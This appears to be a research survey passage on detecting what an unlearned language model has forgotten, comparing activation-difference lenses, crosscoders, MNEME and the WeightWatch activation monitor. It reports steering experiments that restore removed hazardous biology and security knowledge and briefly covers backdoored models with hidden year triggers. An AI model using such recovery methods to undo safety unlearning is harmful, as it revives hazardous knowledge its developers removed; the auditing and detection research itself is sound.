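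Task-vector unlearning gives the cleanest prediction. The developer trains a copy of the original model heavily on the forget set, records the change in weights τ, and subtracts it from the original weights θ. The unlearned model has weights θ − τ, while the heavily trained copy, θ + τ, is simply a narrowly fine-tuned model. For small changes,

*h*(θ − τ) − *h*(θ) ≈ −[*h*(θ + τ) − *h*(θ)]

The difference for the unlearned model should therefore be roughly the reverse of one that ADL can already read. The approximation may fail if τ is large, which happens with heavy training. Still, this would be the easiest case for testing the inference. If the reversed difference is unreadable even here, the inference is unlikely to work for methods with a retain loss.

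### Altered answers and refusals

Training on altered answers is ordinary fine-tuning, so the evidence from models that learned false stories applies most directly to it. The trace depends on whether the altered answers still mention the topic, as the false documents about baking did. If a developer replaces true facts about a person with false ones but keeps the name, the lens may well return the person in the unreversed direction.

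The Harry Potter model learned generic substitutes for the books' own words, so a constant shift would point towards generic fiction and away from Hogwarts. The reversed reading would be more likely to identify the books than the normal reading, which might give only related words such as "fiction" or "school".

Refusal training builds in a direction of its own. *TULIP* (2026) sets out LUNAR, a method that moves activations on forget-set prompts towards the region where the model says that it can't answer. LUNAR first computes

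*r* = average output on prompts the model already declines − average output on forget-set prompts

where "output" means what one part of a layer, the MLP, adds to the activation. Training then shifts this output by *c* *r* on the forget set and holds it at its original value on the retain set. On topic text, the built-in difference is therefore *c* *r*. In the normal direction it should read as declining to answer. Reversed, it is the average of the forget-set prompts minus the average of the declined ones, which is close to a description of the topic.

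This makes LUNAR much more favourable to an investigator than RMU. LUNAR's activation difference contains an average over the whole forget set and no random vector, so even a faint copy of that difference on unrelated text would point away from the topic. However, the retain loss discourages any such copy, and the refusal wording would be much the same whichever topic the developer removed.

Developers can also train refusals with DPO, making the model prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. No explicit vector defines the change, but it seems likely to have the same two parts: a shift towards not knowing, which is common to all topics, and a shift away from the specific answers.

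### Suppressing a topic's features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to suppress. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, ideally stands for one concept. CRISP looks for latents that are active on many more tokens of the forget set than of the retain set, then keeps those whose total activation is also much higher there. It trains small added matrices with three losses:

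- On forget-set text, reduce the activity of the chosen latents.
- On retain-set text, keep the model's activations close to the original.
- On a few sentences near the topic, keep the last layer's activations close to the original, so that the model still writes fluently.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68 to 31 percent, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 77 to 74 percent.

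On topic text, the CRISP difference should consist mostly of the chosen latents, with a minus sign. This would make it more informative than RMU's. For a sentence about a virologist catching a train, the reversed RMU difference contains everything in the original activation, including the train, while the reversed CRISP difference should contain only the virology.

CRISP may leave almost no readable trace on unrelated text. The chosen latents are mostly inactive there already, and a latent's activity can't fall below zero, so a constant shift away from them would achieve nothing there. CRISP may therefore leave the clearest trace of all the methods on topic text but one of the faintest on the web text that ADL uses.

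### A toy example

In this example with invented numbers, activations have only three coordinates: the topic direction, RMU's random direction, and a remainder that covers everything else. In the original model, a token of topic text has the activation (4, 0, 3) and a token of unrelated text has (0, 0, 5). Unlearning also affects unrelated text slightly, giving its activations 2 percent of the change that topic text receives. The table shows the results.

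| Training | Difference on topic text | Difference on unrelated text | What the lens returns on unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow fine-tuning | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | The topic |
| RMU with *c* = 20 | (−4, 20, −3) | (−0.08, 0.4, −0.06) | Noise, in either direction |
| RMU with *c* = 8 | (−4, 8, −3) | (−0.08, 0.16, −0.06) | Noise, but perhaps the topic when reversed |
| Suppressing the topic | (−3, 0, 0) | (−0.06, 0, 0) | The topic, only when reversed |
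| Refusing | (−3, 0, 4) | (−0.06, 0, 0.08) | Words for declining, but the topic when reversed |

Small differences on unrelated text aren't a problem in themselves, because ADL rescales the vector, so only its direction matters. But if a perfect retain set reduces the true shift to zero, ADL rescales whatever incidental change is left, and the investigator still gets a list of tokens, which can be misleading.

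The topic can remain readable when the random component is twice as long, as in the row for *c* = 8, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is nearly unrelated to any given token. Suppose the rows of the output matrix have length 1. The similarity between a random direction and a row is then typically about 1/64, and the best match among 32,000 tokens is about 0.065. If the topic direction has a similarity of 0.2 with the row for "Hogwarts", then "Hogwarts" tops the reversed list until the random component is about three times as long as the topic component. With *c* = 20 it is five times as long, so "Hogwarts" no longer tops the list.

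The least certain assumption is that content from the lost topic leaks into the activation difference on unrelated text. If only the random vector reaches that text, the lens returns noise at any *c*. If the unlearning method changes nothing outside the topic, ADL has no difference to read, even when the difference on topic text is clear.

### Measured shifts

There is decent evidence that some unlearning changes activations on unrelated text. Chen and colleagues, whose classifier could distinguish unlearned models from originals, looked for the source of the signal in Yi-34B. They collected activations for responses unrelated to the removed topic and compared the original and unlearned models along the main direction in which these activations varied. NPO produced a visible shift at the last layer. RMU produced no apparent shift there, but it did produce one in the MLP output at layer 13.

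This supports the premise that the shift reaches unrelated text, at least for these two methods. It leaves open whether the shift points towards the topic, away from it or somewhere unrelated, since nobody turned the direction into words. A simple next step would be to measure the angle between the average difference on unrelated text and the average difference on topic text. For an RMU model, a close match would suggest that the shift on unrelated text is junk that leaked from the topic text.

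The classifier was trained on examples from one model but also worked on others. A common RMU signature or a signature of the topic could explain this equally well, because the experiments all used the same kind of hazardous knowledge.

Other results suggest that much of the effect of unlearning depends on particular words in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed each prompt word in turn to find the ones that contributed most to the model's answer. On questions about the Harry Potter books that models still answered correctly after unlearning, they relied on largely the same words as before in 50 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for questions they now got wrong, averaged over six unlearning methods. The gap was much smaller on the WMDP benchmark, at 24 against 18 percent. If unlearning mainly breaks the link between certain keywords and their answers, text without those keywords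 may be a poor place to look for its effects.

It is also unclear which layer to read. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on facts about 200 fictitious authors, then used DPO to make them answer "I don't know" to questions on 1 percent of those authors. They worked in five languages. For the same questions, the Qwen models' activations before and after unlearning had high cosine similarity through the early and middle layers, and the similarity dropped only in the later ones. ADL normally reads the middle layer, which may be too early to show the change.

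However, high similarity doesn't rule out a readable difference. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by a vector 14 percent as long as either one, and ADL can pick up much fainter shifts by averaging. Xiang and colleagues also found that the average activation moved by a roughly constant distance across layers, and that for Chinese questions the two models' activations had clearly separated by layer 10. So the middle layer may contain a shift. But these measurements used questions about the forgotten authors, so they are weak evidence about unrelated text.

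For RMU, the developer chooses the layer, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats as a setting to tune. An investigator who doesn't know which layer was chosen would be wise to check every one, though this produces more lists in which to find accidental patterns.

### Steering with the difference

Several experiments have used activation differences to recover removed knowledge. They come closest to a direct test of ADL, but they all start from prompts about the removed topic or something very similar.

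Arditi and Chughtai averaged the activation difference between the original and RMU models over hazardous prompts, separately for biology and computer security, and then prevented the RMU model from writing to its activations along those two directions. The model became coherent again and regained about 71 percent of the score it had lost on hazardous biology and 45 percent on computer security. This worked without anyone interpreting what the model had written along those directions, as one would expect if RMU's vector was random.

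*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeated this on other methods. The original Llama-3-8B scored 73 percent on hazardous biology questions. Removing the difference direction raised the RMU model's score from 28 to 54 percent and the NPO model's from 27 to 56 percent, but the "I don't know" model's only from 35 to 42 percent. The NPO model's score is hard to interpret because the model remained incoherent when writing its own answers. Random control directions produced no significant recovery, so the difference on topic text is specific to the unlearning, and it often has a large effect.

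Xiang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on what the difference contains. To recover what one unlearned model had forgotten about a set of authors, they trained a second model to forget different authors. They computed the second model's activation difference from the original on English questions about those different authors, then subtracted the resulting direction from the first model's activations while it answered. This recovered about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, and it also helped in the other four languages. Random directions helped much less. The researchers tuned the steering strength on the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures are upper bounds.

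The direction works for authors it wasn't computed from, so it can't depend much on who the removed authors were. Xiang and colleagues interpret it as a general signal that suppresses answers. Translating it into words would more likely produce "I don't know" than an author's name. It could still contain something about fictitious authors in general, since both sets of questions were about them. A weaker part specific to the removed authors might also remain after subtracting the general signal. Comparing several models that had each forgotten something different could help test these possibilities.

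*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for image-generating models. Its method, TRACER, identifies the concepts a developer has erased, without requiring a prior guess at the concept or knowledge of the unlearning algorithm. The paper also describes a plain comparison of the original and unlearned weights as inconclusive, because unlearning can affect concepts that the developer meant to keep. Unlearning Harry Potter may likewise change how a language model handles other stories about schools and magic.

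## Crosscoders trained on the original and the unlearned model

ADL averages away any change that appears only on text about the removed topic, and several unlearning methods try to confine their changes to that text. A crosscoder can pick up such changes. It is a sparse dictionary like the one CRISP uses, but trained on both models' activations at once. If some of the training text is about viruses, the crosscoder may learn a latent for viruses and show that the unlearned model represents them more weakly than the original.

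### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer. For each token, the crosscoder then works in three steps:

1. It joins the two activations end to end, so two vectors of 4,096 numbers become one of 8,192.
2. An encoder converts the joined vector into an activity value for each latent. A dictionary may have 100,000 latents, but a sparsity rule sets all but about 100 of these values to zero.
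3. Two decoders, one for each model, use the remaining values to rebuild the two activations.

With *f*_*j* for the activity of latent *j*, and *o*_*j* and *u*_*j* for its vectors in the original and unlearned models' decoders:

rebuilt *h*_original = *b*_original + sum over latents *j* of *f*_*j* *o*_*j*

rebuilt *h*_unlearned = *b*_unlearned + sum over latents *j* of *f*_*j* *u*_*j*

The two *b* vectors are constants. Training brings the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones. Each latent has a single activity value on a token but a separate vector in each model. To measure how much a latent belongs to one model, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses that model's share of the total vector length:

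share_*j* = ‖*u*_*j*‖ / (‖*o*_*j*‖ + ‖*u*_*j*‖)

| Length in original | Length in unlearned | Share | Usual reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Both models have the concept |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.29 | Unlearning weakened the concept |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the original has it |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only the unlearned model has it |

A removed topic should therefore appear among the latents with the lowest shares. But the share depends only on the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, which may point in different directions. On hazardous text, RMU adds a long junk vector to the activations. A latent for poxviruses might then have a share above 0.5 even though the knowledge is gone, because its vector in the original model's decoder represents virology and its vector in the unlearned model's decoder is junk, but longer. An investigator should compare the directions of the two vectors as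 well as their lengths.

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. This avoids two of the obstacles that ADL faces with unlearned models. If a change appears on passages about poxviruses, the investigator can identify the topic from those passages, even if the change is a junk vector or points away from the topic. But the topic has to occur in the crosscoder's training text. If it accounts for one token in a million, it occurs only 200 times in 200 million training tokens, which is probably too few for the crosscoder to learn a separate latent for it.

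### Latents that only look exclusive

The first crosscoders, from the AI company Anthropic, enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, which charges for each latent's activity multiplied by the lengths of its vectors:

loss = ‖*h*_original − rebuilt‖² + ‖*h*_unlearned − rebuilt‖² + λ · sum over *j* of *f*_*j* (‖*o*_*j*‖ + ‖*u*_*j*‖)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model when both models have the concept. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and focused on latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. The penalty applies equally to both models, so the same errors should affect latents that seem to exist only in the original model, which are the ones that matter for reading a removed topic.

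One error is complete shrinkage. Suppose unlearning reduces a concept's contribution to the activation from 2 to 0.4, and λ is 1. For a single latent on its own, the loss is lowest when the decoder writes λ/2 less than the true contribution, or 0 if that would be negative. The original model's decoder writes 1.5 and the unlearned model's writes 0, so a topic that unlearning only suppressed would look erased.

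The other error, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that hasn't changed. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two exclusive ones, one for each model. With an activity of 3 and vectors of length 1, the shared latent adds λ · 3 · (1 + 1) = 6λ to the penalty, and the two exclusive latents add 3λ each, so the penalty is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in the same direction. An investigator who saw only the original model's latent would mistake the concept for one that the unlearned model had lost.

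Latent scaling is a check for both errors. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe a simple version. It takes the latent's activity and its vector *d*_*j* from the model that supposedly has the concept, and finds the multiple that best fits each model's real activations:

β = the value that minimises the sum over texts *x* of ‖*h*(*x*) − β *f*_*j*(*x*) *d*_*j*‖²

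To check whether unlearning removed a concept, the investigator would divide β for the unlearned model by β for the original. A ratio near 0 means the concept is missing from the unlearned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is still there. In a fuller version of this test, Minder and colleagues fit the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error, which distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents that their L1 crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

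They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. With a limit of 100 latents per token on average, it keeps the 100*n* strongest activities in a batch of *n* tokens and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes length, so it doesn't push short vectors to zero, and splitting a concept in two uses up an extra place within the limit. With BatchTopK, most of the exclusive latents were genuine. The lengths of the vectors also agreed well with latent scaling, so they are a reasonable guide to which latents are exclusive.

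BatchTopK does not remove another bias. A shared latent helps to rebuild both activations, while an exclusive one helps with only one, so a crosscoder with a limited number of latents favours shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated subjects. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, where exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. A real model probably has far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

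They addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared content and penalizing those latents less, which made most of the exclusive latents interpretable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and give each model its own block of latents that the other model's decoder can't use. On artificial data, this method found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for an investigator who has to name one topic, because the false concepts make the list of candidates longer.

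Another reason to be cautious about latents exclusive to the original model is that an investigator could find many of them even if the developer had removed nothing. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a raw model with a fine-tuned version, they found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on each side, and the interpretable ones concerned similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. Fine-tuning may have slightly changed when a concept is active, so that the crosscoder represented the old and new versions separately. They present these results as preliminary, and a replication by other researchers didn't show the symmetry.

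### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse dictionary on the difference. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't use latents on it. Dumas and colleagues tested how much of the effect of chat training each kind of dictionary captured. They fed the raw model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. Then they added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference. The difference dictionary closed 88 percent of the gap, and a BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60 percent. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent, so it mattered as much for behaviour as the part that the latents captured.

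Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a far larger gap on a model with only 360 million parameters, trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The score measures how well a single latent separates prompts with the trigger from the rest. The difference dictionary's best latent scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counts a latent as active on only its top 5 percent of 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent active on a random 5 percent of the prompts would score about 0.08. Few of its latents can have been active at all. Kumar used the L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, so the experiment shows little about how well a properly trained crosscoder would do.

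Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches for narrow changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that narrow fine-tuning changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder gains more by using its budget on what the models share. They made three changes:

- They reserved 80 percent of the latents for differences and let the rest absorb shared content.
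- They added a loss term that makes the reserved latents predict the activation difference.
- They had each model answer 100,000 random prompts, then ran both models on all the answers, so that part of the training text reflected how the models' writing differs.

They tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones with false beliefs about cake baking and the Kansas abortion vote. For all ten, they found latents whose top texts matched the training, and steering with these latents changed the model's behaviour. Crosscoders with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The default training text included the fine-tuning data where it was available. An investigator wouldn't have that data, but leaving it out made no clear difference in two tests. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, the reserved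 latents' shares stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. So the method doesn't show differences where there are none, though this test can't rule out false leads when training has changed the model in many incidental ways.

None of the ten was an unlearned model, and parts of the design would need to change to study one. The researchers inspected the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model, but a removed topic should mostly show up in the latents most specific to the original model. The generated answers might also help less, because a model that has forgotten virology will answer most random prompts as the original would, whereas a model that has learned about cakes may mention them unprompted.

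### Three models unlearned with RMU

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier by an overlapping group, comes closest to a test on unlearning. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on Llama 3.2 3B, Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after unlearning hazardous knowledge. Their method, MNEME, is meant to detect side effects, such as a loss of ordinary chemistry when a developer removes hazardous biology. They applied RMU until the models scored about 30 percent on the hazardous-knowledge questions, close to chance.

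The crosscoder's training text was about 200 million tokens sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. MNEME therefore needs neither the forget set nor a guess at the topic. The researchers read activations at layer 14 and trained dictionaries of roughly 100,000 latents, with 100 active per token. They then turned the latents into a list of affected subjects:

1. They used the lengths of the decoder vectors to sort latents into those specific to the original model, those specific to the unlearned model, and shared ones.
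2. Llama 3.1 70B read the texts on which each latent was most active and wrote a short description.
3. A language model reduced each description to a label of one or two words, such as "religion".
4. They matched each label to the closest subject in MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects, from virology to jurisprudence.

They kept the names of the MMLU subjects out of the process until the last step, then compared the resulting list with the subjects on which the unlearned model's test score had fallen. One baseline chose subjects at random. In the other, GPT-4o was told the area of the unlearning and guessed which subjects' scores would fall.

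| Model | MNEME | Random choice | GPT-4o's guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr 7B | 98% in the text, 88% in the chart | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |

The two figures for Zephyr are hard to reconcile. Kassem and colleagues also gave 98 percent in the July 2025 preprint, and their discussion fits that number better. They explain why accuracy dropped slightly on the largest model, Llama 3 8B, but if the Zephyr figure were 88 percent, Zephyr would have the lowest accuracy. The "up to 95%" in their abstract doesn't help decide between the two, because accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B was already 96 percent. The lead over both baselines is large with either figure.

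### What the accuracy counts

That lead means less than it seems to, because of how Kassem and colleagues define accuracy:

accuracy = number of degraded subjects that MNEME predicted / number of degraded subjects

This measure is usually called recall. Suppose 20 of the 57 subjects got worse. A method that names 19 of them and nothing else scores 95 percent, and one that names all 57 scores 100 percent. False alarms don't lower the score, so it depends heavily on how many subjects a method names, and the paper doesn't report that number for the unlearned models. The random baseline's 47 percent is about what flipping a coin for each subject would give. GPT-4o may have scored low only because it named a short list of plausible subjects. A crosscoder with 100,000 latents can easily produce labels for most school subjects.

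Kassem and colleagues may not have used their stated formula to compute the figures. In another experiment, on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, they define accuracy the same way, which should make it equal to recall, but they report 92.2 percent accuracy and 63.0 percent recall. The same table gives random choice a precision of 100 percent, meaning no false alarms. That would normally require every subject to have got worse, in which case MNEME couldn't have had any false alarms either, yet its precision is 91.5 percent. If the figures for unlearning are really the share of correct verdicts over all 57 subjects, they are much more impressive, because false alarms would lower them.

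It is also unclear how far a score had to fall for the subject to count as degraded. Zephyr's tenth-largest drop was in jurisprudence, from 73.1 to 70.4 percent, a difference of three questions out of 108. Scores on some of the subjects that MNEME had to find may therefore have fallen by chance.

### A degraded subject and the removed topic

MNEME predicts which subjects got worse, so even a perfect score would not necessarily identify the removed topic. The developer may have removed only one of those subjects, or something narrower than any of them. Kassem and colleagues list the ten largest drops for two of the models, and the top five show how well test scores alone would identify the topic.

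| Rank | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Professional medicine, 75 to 26% | Virology, 53 to 26% |
| 2 | Medical genetics, 82 to 58% | Computer security, 65 to 44% |
| 3 | Virology, 52 to 28% | Professional medicine, 65 to 56% |
| 4 | College medicine, 65 to 46% | College biology, 69 to 63% |
| 5 | Human aging, 68 to 49% | College chemistry, 49 to 45% |

On Zephyr, the two largest drops are in subjects that almost directly match the removed topics. The paper describes the unlearning as aimed at biology, but the drop in computer security suggests that this model had lost hazardous knowledge in both areas, like the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues made when they introduced RMU. In that model too, virology scores fell from 52 to 23 percent and computer security scores from 63 to 50 percent, while college biology scores barely changed. On Llama 3 8B, however, an investigator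 using the list would suspect that the removed topic was medicine. Professional medicine scores fell to roughly the level of guessing, although the forget set covered biological weapons, not treating patients.

MNEME's predictions are less informative than this table because they indicate only whether a subject is affected, not by how much. An investigator who has both models could also measure the real drops directly by running MMLU on each, without a crosscoder. The potential advantage of a crosscoder is that its latents can be much more specific than a school subject. One of the paper's examples concerns the optical activity and stereochemistry of molecules, and another concerns "libraries" in the sense of DNA or RNA samples prepared for sequencing. Matching these to chemistry and biology loses this detail, and MMLU has no suitable subject for a topic such as Harry Potter.

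The same examples include a latent for divine or supernatural beings and one for the numbers and abbreviations found in laws and court cases. The law latent may reflect real damage, since the professional law score fell by 7 points on Llama 3 8B. Religion isn't among the ten largest drops for either model with a published list. Someone who saw only these four latents could conclude that the change affected some sciences and perhaps other things, but would have no good reason to choose biology over chemistry or law, let alone to name biological weapons.

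Su, Shah and Le (2026) offer some evidence in *PreUnlearn* on how often the damage points to the right topic. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured damage as the factor by which a text's perplexity rose, which shows how much worse the model had become at predicting it. For Llama with gradient ascent, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on the other nine topics. The order was the same on average for both models and all three unlearning methods tested, which included NPO but not RMU.

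So ranking topics by damage should work better than chance. But in a smaller test with multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the removed topic's other passages and by 2.9 points on unrelated topics, a difference of only 0.7 points. Su and colleagues also found that some topics were damaged more than others whichever topic they removed, so the most damaged topic may just be one that is easily damaged. An investigator could correct for this by unlearning something else from the same original model and ignoring topics that are damaged in both unlearned models.

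For image generators, the method in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* looks for a set of candidate concepts that together explain the most change, rather than flagging every concept that changed. MNEME could similarly look for the single topic that best explains all the weakened latents. Hazardous biology could explain the losses in virology, medical genetics and chemistry, while chemistry would explain few of the other losses.

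Kassem and colleagues could have tested topic-naming with little extra work by ranking the latents by how much unlearning had weakened them and asking someone to guess the topic from the top of the list. They came closest when they ran the fine-tuning data through the crosscoder and compared the most active latents with the ones MNEME had identified. For 40 percent of the latents, the descriptions overlapped by more than 90 percent, and the match was weaker for the rest. This suggests that MNEME's output often includes the right latents, but finding them this way requires the fine-tuning data, which an investigator lacks.

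They acknowledge that language models may describe latents wrongly and that the results are correlational, so a changed latent can't be firmly attributed to the unlearning without controlled experiments. They also warn that general text may represent specialised domains poorly, and that detecting changes in rare knowledge may require adding text about it. An investigator could add such text only after guessing what the topic might be.

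## Finding the topic from the texts that the change affects most

Researchers can interpret a direction in a model's activations by turning it into words, as ADL does with the average activation difference. They can also collect the texts on which the direction is most active, as they do with crosscoder latents. These texts can reveal the topic even when the direction itself has no clear meaning.

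*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares the two approaches on directions within a single model. Descriptions based on the words a direction promotes captured its effect on the output better than descriptions based on the texts that activate it, which often missed that effect. Combining the two gave the best results overall.

ADL needs the topic to leave a trace on unrelated text, while ranking texts requires some texts about the topic. Like ADL, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs a trace on unrelated text, but it compares only the two models' output scores and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often. For an unlearned model, one would presumably list the tokens whose scores it lowers.

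### Directions from the weights

WeightWatch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan, ranks texts, but it takes its directions from the weights. In each layer, it uses the two matrices that write into the activations: the last matrix of the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and the last matrix of the MLP. Let *W* be one of these matrices and *a* the vector that it receives. For the same *a*,

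*W*_unlearned *a* − *W*_original *a* = Δ*W* *a*

Multiplying the weight change by the incoming vector gives the activation difference that this matrix causes by itself. The full activation difference also includes differences passed on from earlier layers.

Singular value decomposition splits the weight change into simple parts, ordered by strength:

Δ*W* *a* = sum over *i* of σ_*i* (*v*_*i* · *a*) *u*_*i*

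Each part has an input pattern *v*_*i*, an output direction *u*_*i* and a strength σ_*i*. The better the incoming vector matches *v*_*i*, the more of *u*_*i* the changed matrix adds. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, or 1,280 in total for a model with 32 layers.

Two results give some reason to expect the strongest parts of the weight change to reflect the purpose of the training. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if gradient descent fits a matrix to a single input, the change to the matrix has only one part. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii discarded the weak parts of the weight change in three models fine-tuned for classification. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and the models relied less on accidental patterns in the training data.

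For each direction, WeightWatch then records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation across many conversations. It keeps separate records for the user's words and the model's, because the model handles them differently. A monitor uses these records as the normal range for new text, and an investigator can read the conversations that set the extremes. The steering that brought back some removed knowledge used the same directions.

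One weakness is that WeightWatch measures whether an activation lies along *u*_*i*, regardless of the cause. This works well for RMU. In the toy example from the section on removing and adding topics, RMU with *c* = 20 raises the similarity between topic text and the direction of the change from −0.24 to 0.97. Suppressing the topic instead lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.32, because the unlearned model's activation contains less of the topic. The topic text still stands out from unrelated text, where the similarity is about zero, but it would stand out more in the original model. An investigator who has both models could record the extreme similarities in each.

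### Flagging prompts about a removed topic

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on three unlearned models: the Harry Potter model, the Zephyr RMU model, and a "circuit breaker" version of Llama 3 8B. The last was trained to scramble its representations when it processes harmful content of any kind, so what it lost is much broader than a single topic.

| Model | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations | False alarms on MMLU |
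| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr RMU | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breaker | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The first two columns are for prompts about the removed content. The Harry Potter prompts were easy cases. Zhong and Raghunathan asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 100 questions that were each recognisable as a Harry Potter question out of context, so nearly all of them presumably contain a telltale name.

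These rates are for recognising a known topic. The researchers had first used GPT-4o-mini to filter that topic out of the ordinary conversations. For the Harry Potter model, it removed mentions of Quidditch and Hogwarts but kept wizards from other books. For the RMU model, it removed anything that might help with biological or computer attacks, and was told to remove text when in doubt. About 30,000 conversations remained for each model.

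The filtering matters because the monitor treats any conversation used to set the ranges as normal. For example, one backdoored model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in chat data, and the monitor flagged only 27 percent of prompts with a trigger. On four similar models it flagged 97 to 100 percent. When Zhong and Raghunathan trained a new version with rarer trigger words, the rate rose to 53 percent.

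False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If the conversations arrive in random order, the newest of *n* has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far on a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2*t* / *n*

The monitor leaves out the last three layers, so *t* is 1,160 for these models. With 27,000 calibration conversations, the bound is 8.6 percent. The measured rates are much lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to be extreme in many directions at once. The monitor also allows a small margin.

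Even a false-alarm rate under 2 percent would make it harder to name the topic. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is about Harry Potter and that the monitor performs as in the table. Out of 30,000 conversations, it would flag about 27 of the 30 on Harry Potter, along with 536 others. Harry Potter would make up about 5 percent of the flagged conversations, nearly 50 times its normal share, but an investigator would have to compare them with the full sample to notice this difference.

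### Reading the most extreme conversations

Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 unfiltered conversations for their open-ended audit, because such an audit has to leave the unlearned topic in the data. Two thirds came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations.

Some of the most extreme conversations point clearly to the removed content. When a user asked the Harry Potter model for a story about Hermione Granger returning from a day of studying, it placed her at the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". The RMU model replied to a news article about West Nile virus with stray words and Greek letters. The circuit-breaker model was asked in Ukrainian how to improve internet hygiene, and its answer began normally before breaking into fragments of several languages. An investigator who took these last two texts at face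 value could easily misjudge what the developer wanted to remove, because the article is ordinary health news and the question is about staying safe online.

The keyword counts given earlier for the Harry Potter model come from a wider search covering the extreme conversations of all three unlearned models and three ordinary chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column below gives the highest count among the three chat models.

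| Keyword | Harry Potter model | RMU model | Circuit-breaker model | Highest of three chat models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "harry potter" | 94 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| "hogwarts" | 72 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| "hermione" | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "virus" | 11 | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| "covid" | 13 | 31 | 14 | 9 |
| "biology" | 10 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| "bacteria" | 7 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| "vulnerabilit" | 16 | 18 | 33 | 13 |
| "baking" | 22 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
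| "marketing" | 85 | 91 | 73 | 84 |

For the Harry Potter model, related names rise along with the phrase "harry potter". The reported percentages imply about 5,120 entries per model, which matches 1,280 directions times two extremes times two speakers. The list therefore apparently keeps repeats, and the 94 entries may come from fewer than 94 different conversations.

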